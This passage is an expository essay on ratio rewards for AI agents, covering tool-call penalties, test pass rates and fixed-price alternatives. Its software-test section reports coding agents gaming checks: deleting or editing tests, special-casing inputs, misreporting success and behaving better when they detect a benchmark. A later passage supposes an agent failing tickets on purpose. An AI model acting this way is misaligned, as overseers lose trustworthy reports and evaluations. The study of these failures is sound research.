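The reward may not fully explain the gains and losses in accuracy. Wang and colleagues also changed the prompt to tell the model to make every search count. They found GRPO unstable and report that OTC delayed its collapse, which may explain part of the gain in accuracy. In another test, they doubled the whole reward for the 7B PPO model, which should hardly affect which policy is best, but accuracy fell from 44.6% to 35.4%. A difference of five points between two training runs may therefore have little to do with the penalty for searching.

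On competition mathematics, with code as the tool, OTC at least halved the number of calls in all four comparisons. Accuracy was unchanged in one comparison and fell by 3.3 points, or one problem on a 30-problem exam, in the other three.

### Adding instead of multiplying

Wang and colleagues also tried adding the tool factor to the correctness score. They give no figures, but in a footnote they call this additive form unstable and report that the model earned more reward by making fewer calls without getting the answer right.

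The size of the search penalty may have been the problem. When the two terms are added, the first search lowers the reward by 0.134 whether or not the answer is right. The 3B model got 22.6% right without searching and 35.5% with about one search per question under OTC, a gain of 0.129. Never searching would therefore score 1 + 0.226 = 1.226, and searching once would score 0.866 + 0.355 = 1.221. When the terms are multiplied, searching once scores clearly higher, at 0.307 against 0.226 for never searching.

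Wang and colleagues do not do this rough calculation, and the two models differed in training as well as in access to search. Still, the calculation suggests that a smaller additive penalty might have worked. At a third of the weight, the first search would incur a penalty of about 0.045, far less than it gains.

An additive penalty also reflects the resources used more closely, since a search uses the same amount whether or not the answer is right. Multiplying by correctness gives every wrong answer a reward of zero, however many searches the model made, so the model has no direct reason to stop searching on a question it can't answer. In one of Ye and colleagues' experiments, more than half of the calls their method saved came from runs that had used up the limit of 20 calls, and nearly all of those runs had ended in a wrong answer.

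Ye and colleagues object that an additive penalty can rank a failure above a success. With a penalty of 0.134 per call, a right answer after eight calls scores about −0.07, while a wrong answer with no calls scores 0. This ranking is correct if avoiding a call really is worth 0.134 of a right answer. A designer who wants every success to beat every failure can keep the penalty per call times the maximum number of calls below 1, which means a penalty of less than 0.05 with a limit of 20 calls.

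Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Act Wisely*. They argue that under GRPO, a heavy penalty on tool calls suppresses useful calls, while a light one has almost no effect because differences in correctness dominate the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. Those differences do dominate when a group contains both right and wrong answers. But when every answer is right, only the penalty varies, so the division inflates it, just as it inflates a tiny reward for abstaining. A light penalty may therefore do very little on hard questions and far too much on easy ones.

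### Charging for every call

Srinivasan's toy environment is a clean test of a flat penalty per tool call, because the value of each call is known. As the penalty rose from 0 to 1, the agent stopped using tools on easy tasks first, then on medium ones and finally on hard ones. At a penalty of 1 it made no calls, and its accuracy was 53.5%. The best penalty was 0.10, but Srinivasan scored the agents by subtracting 0.1 per call, so this mostly confirms that training with the same penalty used for scoring works. A third reward added a bonus for each useful call, and the agent made 8.1 calls per task to collect it.

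Calls also differ in price. *ToolOrchestra* trains a small model to delegate work to tools and larger models, and penalizes it for the money and time it uses, weighted by the user's preferences. An unsolved task earns zero reward. The method rescales spending and time separately within each batch, so that the lowest and highest values fall at opposite ends of the scale. The penalty for spending an extra dollar therefore depends on the other attempts in the batch, and a one-cent difference in one batch can count as much as a one-dollar difference in another.

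### Free allowances

Several designs penalise only the calls beyond a set number. *RetroAgent* (2026), which plans how to synthesise chemicals, allows 20 calls to its prediction model without penalty, then penalises each further call by 0.02, up to a total of 0.3. The penalty reaches that maximum at 35 calls, and calls after that add nothing to it.

A fixed allowance suits some tasks better than others, so *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) bases the allowance on the length of a known solution. A task whose known solution uses four calls gets an allowance of six. Removing the penalty for exceeding the allowance lowered the aggregate score on three benchmarks by about nine points. This is probably because the model is also rewarded for matching steps in the known solution, so without the penalty it could increase its reward by making more calls.

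In *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026), cutting the target for tool cost from eight units to four lowered accuracy by 3.14 points, while raising it above eight helped only a little.

Other designs vary the penalty by question. *SAAS* (2026) penalizes every search on questions that don't need one, and only searches beyond the minimum on questions that do. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) gives efficiency less weight when most attempts at a question fail.

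*Learning When Not to Act* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with a multiplicative reward. If 15 of 16 attempts at a question fail, the one right answer keeps at least 94% of its reward, however many calls it took. If only one attempt fails, a right answer with many extra calls can lose up to 94% of its reward. At least two of the 16 attempts have no access to tools, which shows whether the model needs them.

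A 7B model trained this way scored 51.6 on factual questions with 2.08 tool calls per question, compared with 46.8 and 2.87 under plain GRPO. On mathematics, its accuracy rose from 60.2% to 63.5%, but it made no fewer calls. Chen and colleagues also changed how much weight each token gets in the update, so these gains can't all be attributed to the penalty on tool calls.

Tools don't help on every hard question. Mao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ToolVision*, test which questions they help with for a model that answers questions about images. Before reinforcement learning, they sample 16 answers to each question without tools, and if at most eight are right, they sample eight more with tools available. During training, the model gets a bonus for successful tool use on questions that it gets right mainly when it uses tools. On every question, each call after the sixth reduces the reward by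 0.05. When Mao and colleagues gave the same bonus on all questions instead, the model made more useless calls and scored lower on all nine benchmarks.

### Keeping accuracy and efficiency apart

Yan and colleagues calculate separate advantages for correctness and efficiency instead of combining the two in one reward. The correctness advantage compares all the answers in a group, while the efficiency advantage compares only the right ones. A right answer with T tool calls gets an efficiency reward of 1/(T + 1), so one with no calls gets 1. The update weights the correctness advantage by 1 and the efficiency advantage by 0.15.

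With this method, the share of questions on which the model used tools fell from 98% to 2%, and accuracy rose on all five benchmarks. On one set of questions about high-resolution images, accuracy rose from 79.2% to 82.0%. Most of the calls had evidently been useless or harmful. Weighting the efficiency term at 0.20 gave lower accuracy than 0.15 on every benchmark, but higher accuracy than omitting the term on four of the five.

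Even with a fixed weight, the penalty per call varies between groups, because the efficiency advantages are divided by the standard deviation. If a group has two right answers, one with no calls and one with five, their efficiency advantages are about +1 and −1. Two right answers with four and five calls get the same advantages, so saving one call counts as much as saving five.

### When the agent stops calling tools

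Ye and colleagues reimplemented OTC and trained three sizes of Qwen3.5 with it. By the end of training, the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, made only 0.01 tool calls per attempt. In a longer run, its success rate on the training tasks also fell. The two smaller models did not collapse, but the largest was also trained with a higher learning rate, so its size may not explain the collapse.

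Judged by tool productivity, this collapse would have looked like a large improvement. Before it, the model solved 52.1% of GAIA tasks with an average of 5.57 calls per task, for a productivity of 0.094. If it then solved only 10% of tasks with an average of 0.01 calls per task, its productivity would be 10, more than a hundred times higher.

Tool use can also collapse without a penalty on calls. Mao and colleagues saw calls fall to zero when they rewarded only correct answers, probably because the model's tool code often failed and answering directly was safer. In *FaithEyes* (2026), a bonus for helpful tool use also led to almost no calls when the model received it only for correct answers. On questions the model couldn't answer, it had no incentive to keep its code working. Giving the bonus whether or not the answer was correct prevented the collapse. Rewarding efficiency only when the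 answer is correct, as OTC does, is therefore not always safe while the model is still learning to use its tools.

Ye and colleagues think the collapse can happen in two ways. First, a reward that penalises calls but not missing evidence favours making no calls. Second, once every attempt in a group makes the same number of calls, GRPO can't learn from differences in the number of calls. They therefore penalise missing evidence too, and add a known successful run to each group so that training still has a signal if the model stops calling tools. They also object that OTC's target moves as the model changes, so they set a budget for each task before training by asking a language model to cut the known successful run down to its essential steps. Their reward multiplies the value of the result by an efficiency factor between 0.5 and 1.5. With a budget of four calls and the standard setting,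 one more call near the budget lowers the reward by about 0.125, close to OTC's penalty for a first search.

The 27B model trained this way did not collapse. On its more economical setting, it solved 57.4% of GAIA tasks with 5.20 calls each, compared with 51.3% and 10.66 calls before training. But a fixed budget did not always protect accuracy. On 2Wiki, whose questions mostly need only two steps, the 9B model got 63.2% right on its economical setting, compared with 75.8% before training. There were fewer unnecessary calls to remove, and the model seems to have cut calls it needed.

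## Pass rates on software tests

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and checks whether the program does what it should. A computer can run hundreds of tests in seconds, which makes them a quick source of reward for coding agents, which are language models that can read and edit files and run commands. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes the usual training task. The designers take a bug that a public project has already fixed and give the agent the code from before the fix, along with a description of the problem. When the agent finishes, a program runs tests that the agent hasn't seen, and the agent earns the reward if its code passes.

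Benchmarks judge agents in much the same way. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each problem has some tests that fail until someone fixes the bug and others that check whether the fix has broken anything else. An agent solves the problem only if every test passes.

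### Two pass rates

"Pass rate" can mean the share of tests that a program passes on one problem, or the share of problems that an agent solves. Suppose there are ten problems with ten tests each. An agent that passes nine tests on every problem passes 90% of the tests but solves none of the problems. An agent that passes every test on five problems and none on the other five passes 50% of the tests but solves half the problems.

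An agent that chose its own problems could raise its pass rate by picking easy ones, as some surgeons and training centres did with their cases. Benchmark designers prevent this by fixing the list of problems. The tests can be harder to protect because they are often files in the project the agent is editing.

Suppose a program passes 80 of 100 tests. If the agent deletes 15 of the 20 failing tests, the pass rate rises to 80/85, or 94%, although the program is no better. By the marginal rule, removing a failing test always raises the rate if at least one test passes. Skipping the test has the same effect if the rate leaves out skipped tests. The agent could instead add 100 tests that can't fail to the original 100, which would raise the rate to 180/200, or 90%.

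Counting passes against the original 100 tests brings the rate back to 80%. This holds the denominator constant, as in Jensen and Murphy's exception for managers who can't choose how much capital they use. But the agent can still raise the numerator without fixing the underlying fault. For example, it can special-case 15 failing tests by writing code that recognises their inputs and returns the expected answers.

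| What the agent does | Reported pass rate | Rate on the original tests | Likely rate on new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80/100 = 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Deletes 15 failing tests | 80/85 = 94% | 80% | 80% |
| Adds 100 tests that can't fail | 180/200 = 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Edits 15 failing tests to accept its output | 95/100 = 95% | 80% | 80% |
| Special-cases 15 failing tests | 95/100 = 95% | 95% | 80% |
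| Fixes the fault behind 15 failing tests | 95/100 = 95% | 95% | 95% |

The original tests expose every trick except special-casing. To tell special-casing from a real fix, the designer needs to check the same behaviour with tests the agent hasn't seen.

Requiring a full pass doesn't remove the incentive to delete tests. If a program passes 99 of 100 tests, deleting the failing test produces a full pass. If the checker only verifies that the test file ran without an error, an empty file also passes, which amounts to treating a pass rate of 0/0 as 1.

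### Tasks that no honest program can pass

Measuring how often agents do this is hard because someone has to tell false passes from real ones. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this difficulty by making the tasks impossible. It uses 349 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a revised version of SWE-bench, and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems. A language model altered the tests to contradict each problem's written description.

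Each problem has two impossible versions. In the one-off version, one test requires a wrong answer. In the conflicting version, two tests require different answers to the same input. For the SWE-bench problems, Zhong and colleagues checked that the known correct fix failed the altered tests. They told agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was faulty, so an agent could pass only by breaking its instructions.

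GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, compared with 50% of the conflicting tasks for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3. The models cheated much less on the shorter LiveCodeBench problems, where GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks. But the cheating rate depended heavily on the instructions. GPT-5 cheated on as many as 92% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks under looser wording, compared with 1% under the strict wording.

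The models also cheated in different ways. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their false passes. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. They edited tests and used special-casing, but also wrote programs that returned different results for the same input or redefined what counts as equal.

These differences help explain the results when Zhong and colleagues restricted access to the tests. Hiding the tests cut cheating to almost zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable problems, presumably because they could no longer check their work. Making the tests read-only restored most of that performance and stopped agents from editing them. This worked especially well for Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated that way, but it couldn't prevent special-casing.

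Hidden tests are better for scoring programs than for identifying cheats. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that a language model was very good at spotting clear cases of cheating, and that adding hidden tests improved detection very little. One reason may be that a program can also fail a hidden test because of an honest mistake.

The cheating rates in *ImpossibleBench* also include some behaviour that isn't very sinister. In one case, a faulty test required two values to be different when they should have been the same. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed the requirement and left a comment explaining why. It was fair to count this as cheating because the agent disobeyed an explicit instruction, but the new test was correct and the agent hadn't hidden a bug.

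Evidence on whether agents cheat more on hard problems is mixed. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of problems that had originally been easy. Gui, however, found that nearly every model tried a different shortcut, searching for the published fix instead of working it out, and did so mostly on the hardest problems. Both results could be right. When honest work can succeed, an agent has more reason to look for a shortcut if it gets stuck. In *ImpossibleBench*, honest work never succeeds, and an agent may find it easier to cheat on code it understands.

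### Newer models and everyday work

Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, ran the LiveCodeBench tasks on three newer Claude models in November 2026.

| Model | One-off tasks passed | Conflicting tasks passed | Combined rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 1.7% |

Every false pass came from special-casing. The agents could edit the tests, but none left an edited test behind. Scoring these programs against the original tests would therefore have caught none of the cheating.

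The combined rate depends on which tasks are included. A single special case can't satisfy two contradictory tests, so adding the conflicting tasks lowers Sonnet's rate from 43% to 21.7%. These figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-5's 2.9%, because Ghosh gave the agents tools and three submissions, while Zhong and colleagues allowed ten submissions without tools.

Agents have less reason to cheat when they can succeed honestly. Sonnet 5.5 passed 29 of 30 unaltered problems in Ghosh's study. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, reviewed its records of SWE-bench Verified runs and found that in at least 0.2% of them the model passed by disabling checks in the tests. This is a lower bound, but it is far below the cheating rates on impossible tasks.

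In ordinary use, tampering with tests can be part of a wider pattern of overstating success. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misreporting of success in about 2% of them. One agent had to update a set of tests to match a change in the program. It deleted a test that it couldn't convert, which removed that failure from the denominator of its success rate, then announced that the conversion was complete and reported 16 converted tests in that file.

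Benchmarks may understate how often agents cheat elsewhere, because some models behave better when they detect that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs in one artificial environment, but in only 7% when a line in the prompt identified the task as part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1. The experiment was quick and did not involve software tests, so it is only weak evidence about them.

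Reinforcement learning may teach models to cheat. *SpecBench* (2026) cites a study by Thaman in which this training raised the rate at which models exploited flaws in tasks from 0.6% to 13.9%. It also cites Khalifa and colleagues, who found that including just 1% cheating examples in earlier training could lead to widespread cheating during reinforcement learning.

### Partial credit or a full pass

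Even if an agent can't tamper with the tests, the designer has to choose what to reward. Partial credit sets the reward to the share of tests passed, so a program that passes 80 of 100 gets 0.8. A full-pass reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

The full-pass reward often gives no signal on hard problems. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, a group of 16 attempts contains a success only about 15% of the time. In the other 85% of groups, every attempt scores 0, so GRPO gets no learning signal. Partial credit can distinguish between failures, but it also rewards programs that may be no closer to working.

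*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) compares two programs written to replace each number in a grid with the product of all the others, keeping only the remainder after division by 12,345. One program multiplied all the numbers and then divided by each in turn. It passed 84% of the tests but ran out of time on the rest because the product became enormous. The other program used a more promising method but scored lower because of a logical error.

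Suppose the more promising program passed 10% of the tests, and two other attempts passed 20% and 30%. GRPO would then give the slow program an advantage of about +1.7 and the promising one about −0.9. Training would encourage the method that can't succeed and discourage the one that needs a small repair.

To see how common this is, Li and colleagues examined 392 problems on which no attempt in the group passed every test. A language model sorted the failed programs into near misses and dead ends. On 225 problems (57%), partial credit would have reinforced at least one dead end while discouraging at least one near miss. Overall, a training update on these groups barely changed the model's probability of writing a known correct program.

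They then trained three small models with each reward and tested them on 403 new problems. The table shows how often the first attempt passed every test, and how often at least one of 16 attempts did. RLOO is similar to GRPO but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Model and algorithm | One attempt: full-pass reward | One attempt: partial credit | 16 attempts: full-pass reward | 16 attempts: partial credit |
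|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

With a single attempt, the two rewards produced almost equal pass rates in three comparisons, and the full-pass reward did better in the fourth. With 16 attempts, the full-pass reward did better in all four, by about two percentage points. These gaps are small, but partial credit didn't improve pass rates despite its extra signal.

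In the first comparison, the model trained on partial credit initially improved faster than the one trained on the full-pass reward, but then lost its lead. By the end, the two models had the same result, solved or unsolved, on 97% of the 3,521 training problems. So partial credit hadn't helped the model solve many problems that it couldn't solve with the full-pass reward.

Li and colleagues also tried giving partial credit for the first third of training and the full-pass reward after that. This model scored 40.6% with one attempt and 57.8% with 16, almost exactly the same as the model trained on the full-pass reward throughout. Giving harder tests more weight didn't help either, with scores of 40.4% and 55.3%.

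These were small models writing short programs. On a larger project, where an untrained agent might never pass every test, partial credit could still help it start learning. Partial credit may also measure value better when each test covers a separate feature, since users can benefit from nine working features even if the tenth is broken.

### Who decides which tests to remove

Some tests should be removed. If the 15 deleted tests in the earlier example were faulty, 80/85 would be a fairer score than 80/100. But someone would also have to check the 80 tests the program passed, because some of those might be faulty too. An agent rewarded for its pass rate has no incentive to look for them.

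SWE-bench has needed this kind of correction. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three engineers checking each independently. They looked for vague descriptions, tests that rejected correct fixes, and tests that failed because of how the computer was set up. The resulting benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, kept 500 problems.

That review missed many flaws. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its model o3 hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the description didn't mention, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%,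 the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

An agent shouldn't lose credit for failing tests like these. But OpenAI looked for flaws only where o3 had struggled, so the audit provides little information about tests that are too easy to pass. Removing only the 82 flawed problems would also favour models that fail the same problems as o3. Suppose two models each solve 400 of the 500 problems, or 80%, but the first solves none of the 82 and the second solves 30. Without the flawed problems, the first scores 400/418, or 96%, and the second 370/418, or 89%.

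The second model may not deserve credit for those 30. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning included details from the software's later release notes, which helped it guess what the hidden tests required. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified results and recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It didn't publish new scores that excluded the flawed problems.

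Evaluators can also remove problems for practical reasons. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports scores on the 484 of 500 problems that it has validated on its own computers. A model that solves 400 of the full 500 would score between 79% and 83% on this smaller set, depending on how many of the 16 excluded problems it had solved. The exclusion changes scores slightly, but every model is tested on the same 484 problems, and no model influenced which ones were left out.

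An agent that removes a test during its own task has usually just seen the test fail and benefits from the removal, and there may be nobody else to check its decision. It may still be right that the test is faulty, as Claude Sonnet 3.7 was, so it needs a way to report the problem.

Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and ask for human help when they found an error in a task. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it had much less effect on Opus 4.1. Performance on the original problems fell only slightly, so the agents didn't often use the option to avoid valid work.

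That could change if designers trained agents with this option and left the reported tasks out of the score, because this would reward agents for avoiding tasks. To prevent this, designers can keep a reported test in the denominator until a person has reviewed it, and remove it for every agent if it is faulty.

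## Alternatives to a ratio and what each requires

The table compares eight ratios, how someone can raise each one without doing anything useful, and what happened when people tried a remedy.

| Case | Numerator / denominator | Who controls the denominator | How the score rises without value | Remedy tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company division | Profit / assets | The manager | Refuse projects below the current return, or sell assets | Residual income | Investment rose relative to firms that had dropped earnings bonuses |
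| Heart treatment | Survivors / patients treated | Doctors and hospitals | Refuse sick patients, add healthy ones | New York stopped counting patients in cardiogenic shock | More of them had their arteries opened |
| Job training | Trainees with jobs / trainees counted | The training centre | Enrol people who would find work anyway, or delay counting | Higher payments for some groups | Centres enrolled more of them, but probably still picked the strongest |
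| Walking robot | Reward / steps | The robot, by falling | Fall when rewards start to drop | A cost for each restart | Good results when the cost suited the task |
| Long answers | Supported claims / claims made | The model | Make few claims, or add safe irrelevant ones | Reward for covering a checklist as well | Support and coverage both rose |
| Short questions | Right answers / attempts | The model | Skip hard questions | A fixed penalty for errors | Far fewer errors in one study, total abstention in others |
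| Tool use | Right answers / tool calls | The agent | Stop calling tools | A smaller reward for answers that took more calls | Fewer calls, but sometimes lower accuracy |
| Software tests | Tests passed / tests counted | The agent, if it can edit the tests | Delete or rewrite failing tests | Read-only tests | No more edits, but special-casing continued |

In every case, whoever is being scored has some influence over the denominator. They also often know more about each item than the person who designed the score. For example, a surgeon has examined the patient, and a coding agent has just seen the test fail.

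The value of reducing a denominator depends on what it counts. Assets, steps and tool calls are resources, so a saved unit may be useful elsewhere. Patients, questions and claims are attempts, and skipping one is mainly useful for avoiding the harm of a failure. Deleting a failing test neither frees a resource nor prevents harm, so the reward should give no credit for it.

### A support agent

Suppose a company uses an agent to answer customer support tickets. The agent can keep a ticket or pass it to a person, and the company rewards it for the share of kept tickets that it resolves. Each ticket it resolves saves the company $6 of staff time. Each ticket it keeps but fails to resolve costs $4, because an annoyed customer has to start again with a person.

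| Type of ticket | Tickets a week | Agent's chance of resolving one | Value of letting it try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password resets | 400 | 95% | $5.50 |
| Billing questions | 300 | 80% | $4.00 |
| Technical faults | 200 | 50% | $1.00 |
| Disputed charges | 100 | 20% | −$2.00 |

If the agent has a chance p of resolving a ticket, keeping it is worth 6p − 4(1 − p) = 10p − 4 dollars, which is positive when p is above 40%. If the agent resolves N of the D tickets it keeps, the total is 10N − 4D, or 10(N − 0.4D), so c is 0.4. The agent should keep everything except the disputed charges. It would resolve 720 of 900 tickets, or 80%, and save the company $3,600 a week.

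The agent maximises its resolved share by keeping only password resets. It then resolves 95% of its tickets and saves the company at most $2,200. It could save much less, because keeping one reset gives the same expected share as keeping 400.

### Fix the denominator in advance

If the agent can't affect D, then N/D, N and N − cD all rank its policies in the same order. The company only has to choose the right D.

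The company could divide by all 1,000 tickets. Keeping a ticket would then add p to the expected numerator and leave the denominator unchanged, so the agent would face no penalty for keeping it. The agent would keep every ticket, including the disputes, and the company would save $200 less than it could. Accuracy over all questions encourages guessing for the same reason.

Alternatively, the company could require the agent to keep exactly 900 tickets but let it choose which ones. Jensen and Murphy describe a similar arrangement in which managers may choose their assets but not the quantity. The agent would pick the best 900, which is the right answer in this example only because the company knew the right number. With a quota of 600, the agent would turn away 100 billing questions and all the technical faults, and the saving would fall to $3,000.

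Holding the denominator D fixed also doesn't protect the numerator N from manipulation. If the agent decides when a ticket is resolved, it can raise N by closing tickets whose customers have given up. Similarly, a coding agent that can't delete a test can still write code that special-cases it.

### Subtract a price

A difference objective, N − cD, lets the agent decide how much to do. Someone other than the agent has to set c, and the agent's reward has to change in proportion to N − cD.

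For a company's assets, c is the cost of capital. For an attempt, it depends on how much harm a failure does and what happens if the agent declines. Davidov and colleagues define their reward for abstaining as the value of the fallback, such as handing the question to someone else. In the support example, suppose each ticket the agent passes on costs an extra $2 in staff overtime. Keeping a ticket is then better whenever 10p − 4 is above −2, so the threshold falls from 40% to 20%.

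Pan and colleagues instead derive the reward for abstaining from the model's expected gains and losses from answering. This reward measures what the model gives up by abstaining, but not how useful the fallback would be.

The value of c shouldn't depend on the agent's own record. Suppose the company sets c each month to the previous month's resolved share. If the agent starts by keeping everything, its share is 74%. With c at 0.74, it keeps only resets and billing questions, and its share rises to 89%. With c at 0.89, it keeps only resets. These updates are Dinkelbach's iteration, so the company is unintentionally maximising the ratio again.

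Companies often set targets in a similar way. Jensen and Murphy cite a study of 177 large US companies in which 89% based their performance standards on budgets or the previous year's results. Managers then have a reason to avoid an unusually good year, because it raises next year's standard. Jensen and Murphy recommend standards from outside the company, such as the payments it owes its lenders. They warn that another outside standard, the industry average, can reward managers for staying in a bad industry and doing slightly less badly than their competitors.

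They also want pay to be proportional to performance over a wide range, with negative bonuses that the company can deduct from earlier or later ones. If pay starts only above a target, a manager just below it has a strong reason to manipulate the figures. A difference objective would have the same problem if the company paid out only when N − cD passed a target.

A small error in c usually does little harm, because the agent makes the wrong decision only on items that were barely worth keeping or refusing. Suppose 1,000 tickets have chances of success spread evenly from 0 to 1. If c is too high by 0.1, the agent refuses 100 tickets it should have kept. Each was worth 0.05 of a resolved ticket on average, so the total loss is the equivalent of 5 resolved tickets. If c is too high by 0.2, the agent refuses 200 tickets worth 0.1 on average, and the loss is 20. In general, the loss grows with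 the square of the error.

In the support example, any price between 0.2 and 0.5 leads to the same decisions as the correct price of 0.4. At a price of 0.6, the agent refuses the technical faults, which costs $200. At 0.9, the loss is $1,400. Maximising the ratio is like using a price of 0.95.

The evidence on how penalties work in practice is mixed. Balachandran found that companies' residual income rose after they began basing bonuses on it, but average residual income had already been rising the year before. In reinforcement learning, even a correctly set penalty can fail if training gets stuck, as it did in Che and colleagues' runs that ended in near-total abstention.

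### Set a minimum and learn the price

Sometimes nobody can assign a value to c. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a self-driving system that can hand control back to the driver. It is hard to say how many unnecessary handovers are as bad as one mistake. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, add that errors and refusals may have different units.

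A designer may still be able to say how much the agent should attempt. The objective is then to maximise N/D subject to D being at least some minimum m. Let r be the best ratio available under that constraint. By the fractional programming theorem, the best policy also maximises N − rD under the same constraint. A Lagrange multiplier, μ, turns the constraint into a payment for each unit of D, so the agent maximises

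N − rD + μ(D − m) = N − (r − μ)D − μm.

The last term is constant, so the agent acts as if the per-unit penalty were r − μ. When the minimum has no effect, μ is zero and the penalty is r, as for an ordinary ratio. When the minimum forces the agent to do more, μ is positive and the penalty falls below r.

Suppose the support agent has to keep at least 800 tickets. It keeps all the resets and billing questions and half of the technical faults, and resolves 670, or 83.75%. Because it keeps some faults and refuses others, it must be indifferent between keeping and refusing a fault, so the break-even success probability is 0.5. The multiplier is therefore 0.8375 − 0.5 = 0.3375.

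An algorithm can learn this price by trial and error. It trains the agent at one price, checks how many tickets the agent keeps, then lowers the price if that is too few or raises it if that is too many. Hisaki and Ono adjust their restart cost the same way, but they set a maximum number of falls instead of a minimum number of attempts.

This works only if the agent's behaviour responds to the reward for abstaining. In experiments by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, coverage barely changed when they varied that reward. The agent can also respond too sharply. The support agent refuses every technical fault when the reward is just above 0.5 and accepts them all when it is just below, so coverage would jump between 70% and 90%. Franc and colleagues solve this by accepting borderline cases at random with a fixed probability, which would be one half in this example.

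### The risk-coverage curve

Selective classification lets a classifier decline difficult cases. Researchers in this field plot the trade-off as a risk-coverage curve, where risk is the error rate on accepted cases and coverage is the share of cases accepted. The support agent's risk is 5% at 40% coverage, 11% at 70%, 20% at 90% and 26% at 100%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv let the user set a limit on risk. Their method ranks cases by the classifier's confidence and searches for a cutoff that accepts as many as possible, using a statistical bound to keep the true error rate under the limit with a chosen probability (99.9% in their experiments). They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with a network that was about 93.5% accurate when it labelled every image. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

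| Error limit | Images accepted | Error rate on accepted images | Error rate on images added since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | – |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% | 9% |
| 3% | 89.7% | 2.6% | 22% |
| 4% | 93.2% | 3.8% | 34% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% | 40% |
| 6% | 97.8% | 5.7% | 50% |

The method kept error rates close to the chosen limits, but when the limit rises from 4% to 5%, the network gets about 40% of the additional images it accepts wrong. Accepting them makes sense only if a wrong label does less than one and a half times as much harm as a right label does good. Someone who chooses a 5% limit because it sounds cautious may not realise that they are making this trade-off.

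The curve also depends on how well the classifier ranks its answers. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two measures of confidence. At 60% coverage, one gave an error rate of 10% and the other more than 20%.

Franc and colleagues prove that the best policy has the same form whether the designer penalises refusals, maximises coverage under a limit on risk, or minimises risk under a minimum on coverage. The policy accepts a case when the chance of error on it is below some threshold. The designer sets that threshold directly when penalising refusals, but under either limit it depends on the mix of cases.

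This can cause trouble when the mix of tickets changes. If the company allows the support agent a 20% failure rate, the agent keeps 900 tickets, which is correct. If the number of password resets then doubles to 800, the agent could keep all 1,400 tickets and resolve 1,120 of them, exactly 80%. It would therefore take on the disputed charges too, because the extra resets lower its average failure rate enough to keep it within the limit. The disputed charges are no easier than before and still lose $2 each.

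### Let someone else decide what counts

The company could keep the share of tickets resolved as the score but have a dispatcher choose the agent's tickets. Any ticket the agent passes back counts as a failure. The number of tickets can change from week to week, but the agent can't improve its score by refusing any.

This works only if the dispatcher knows enough and has no stake in the ratio. Suppose the dispatcher can recognise resets and billing questions but can't tell technical faults from disputed charges. Those last two types total 300 tickets, and the agent would resolve 120 of them, or 40%. At that rate they are worth nothing on average, so the company saves $3,400 whether or not the dispatcher sends them to the agent. The agent could have told them apart, and the company loses $200 a week by not using that knowledge.

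The agent may also influence the dispatcher indirectly. If the dispatcher estimates the agent's chances of success from its past results, an agent that plans far enough ahead could fail billing questions on purpose until it stops receiving them, which would worsen its record at first but improve it later.

New York's health officials excluded patients in cardiogenic shock from the published results, temporarily in 2006 and permanently from 2008. *Rates of Invasive Management of Cardiogenic Shock in New York* (Bangalore, Guo and colleagues, 2016) examines how treatment changed afterward. According to Healio (2016), a medical news site, the share of heart attack patients in shock who had their arteries opened rose from 31.1% in 2002–2005 to 40.7% from 2008.

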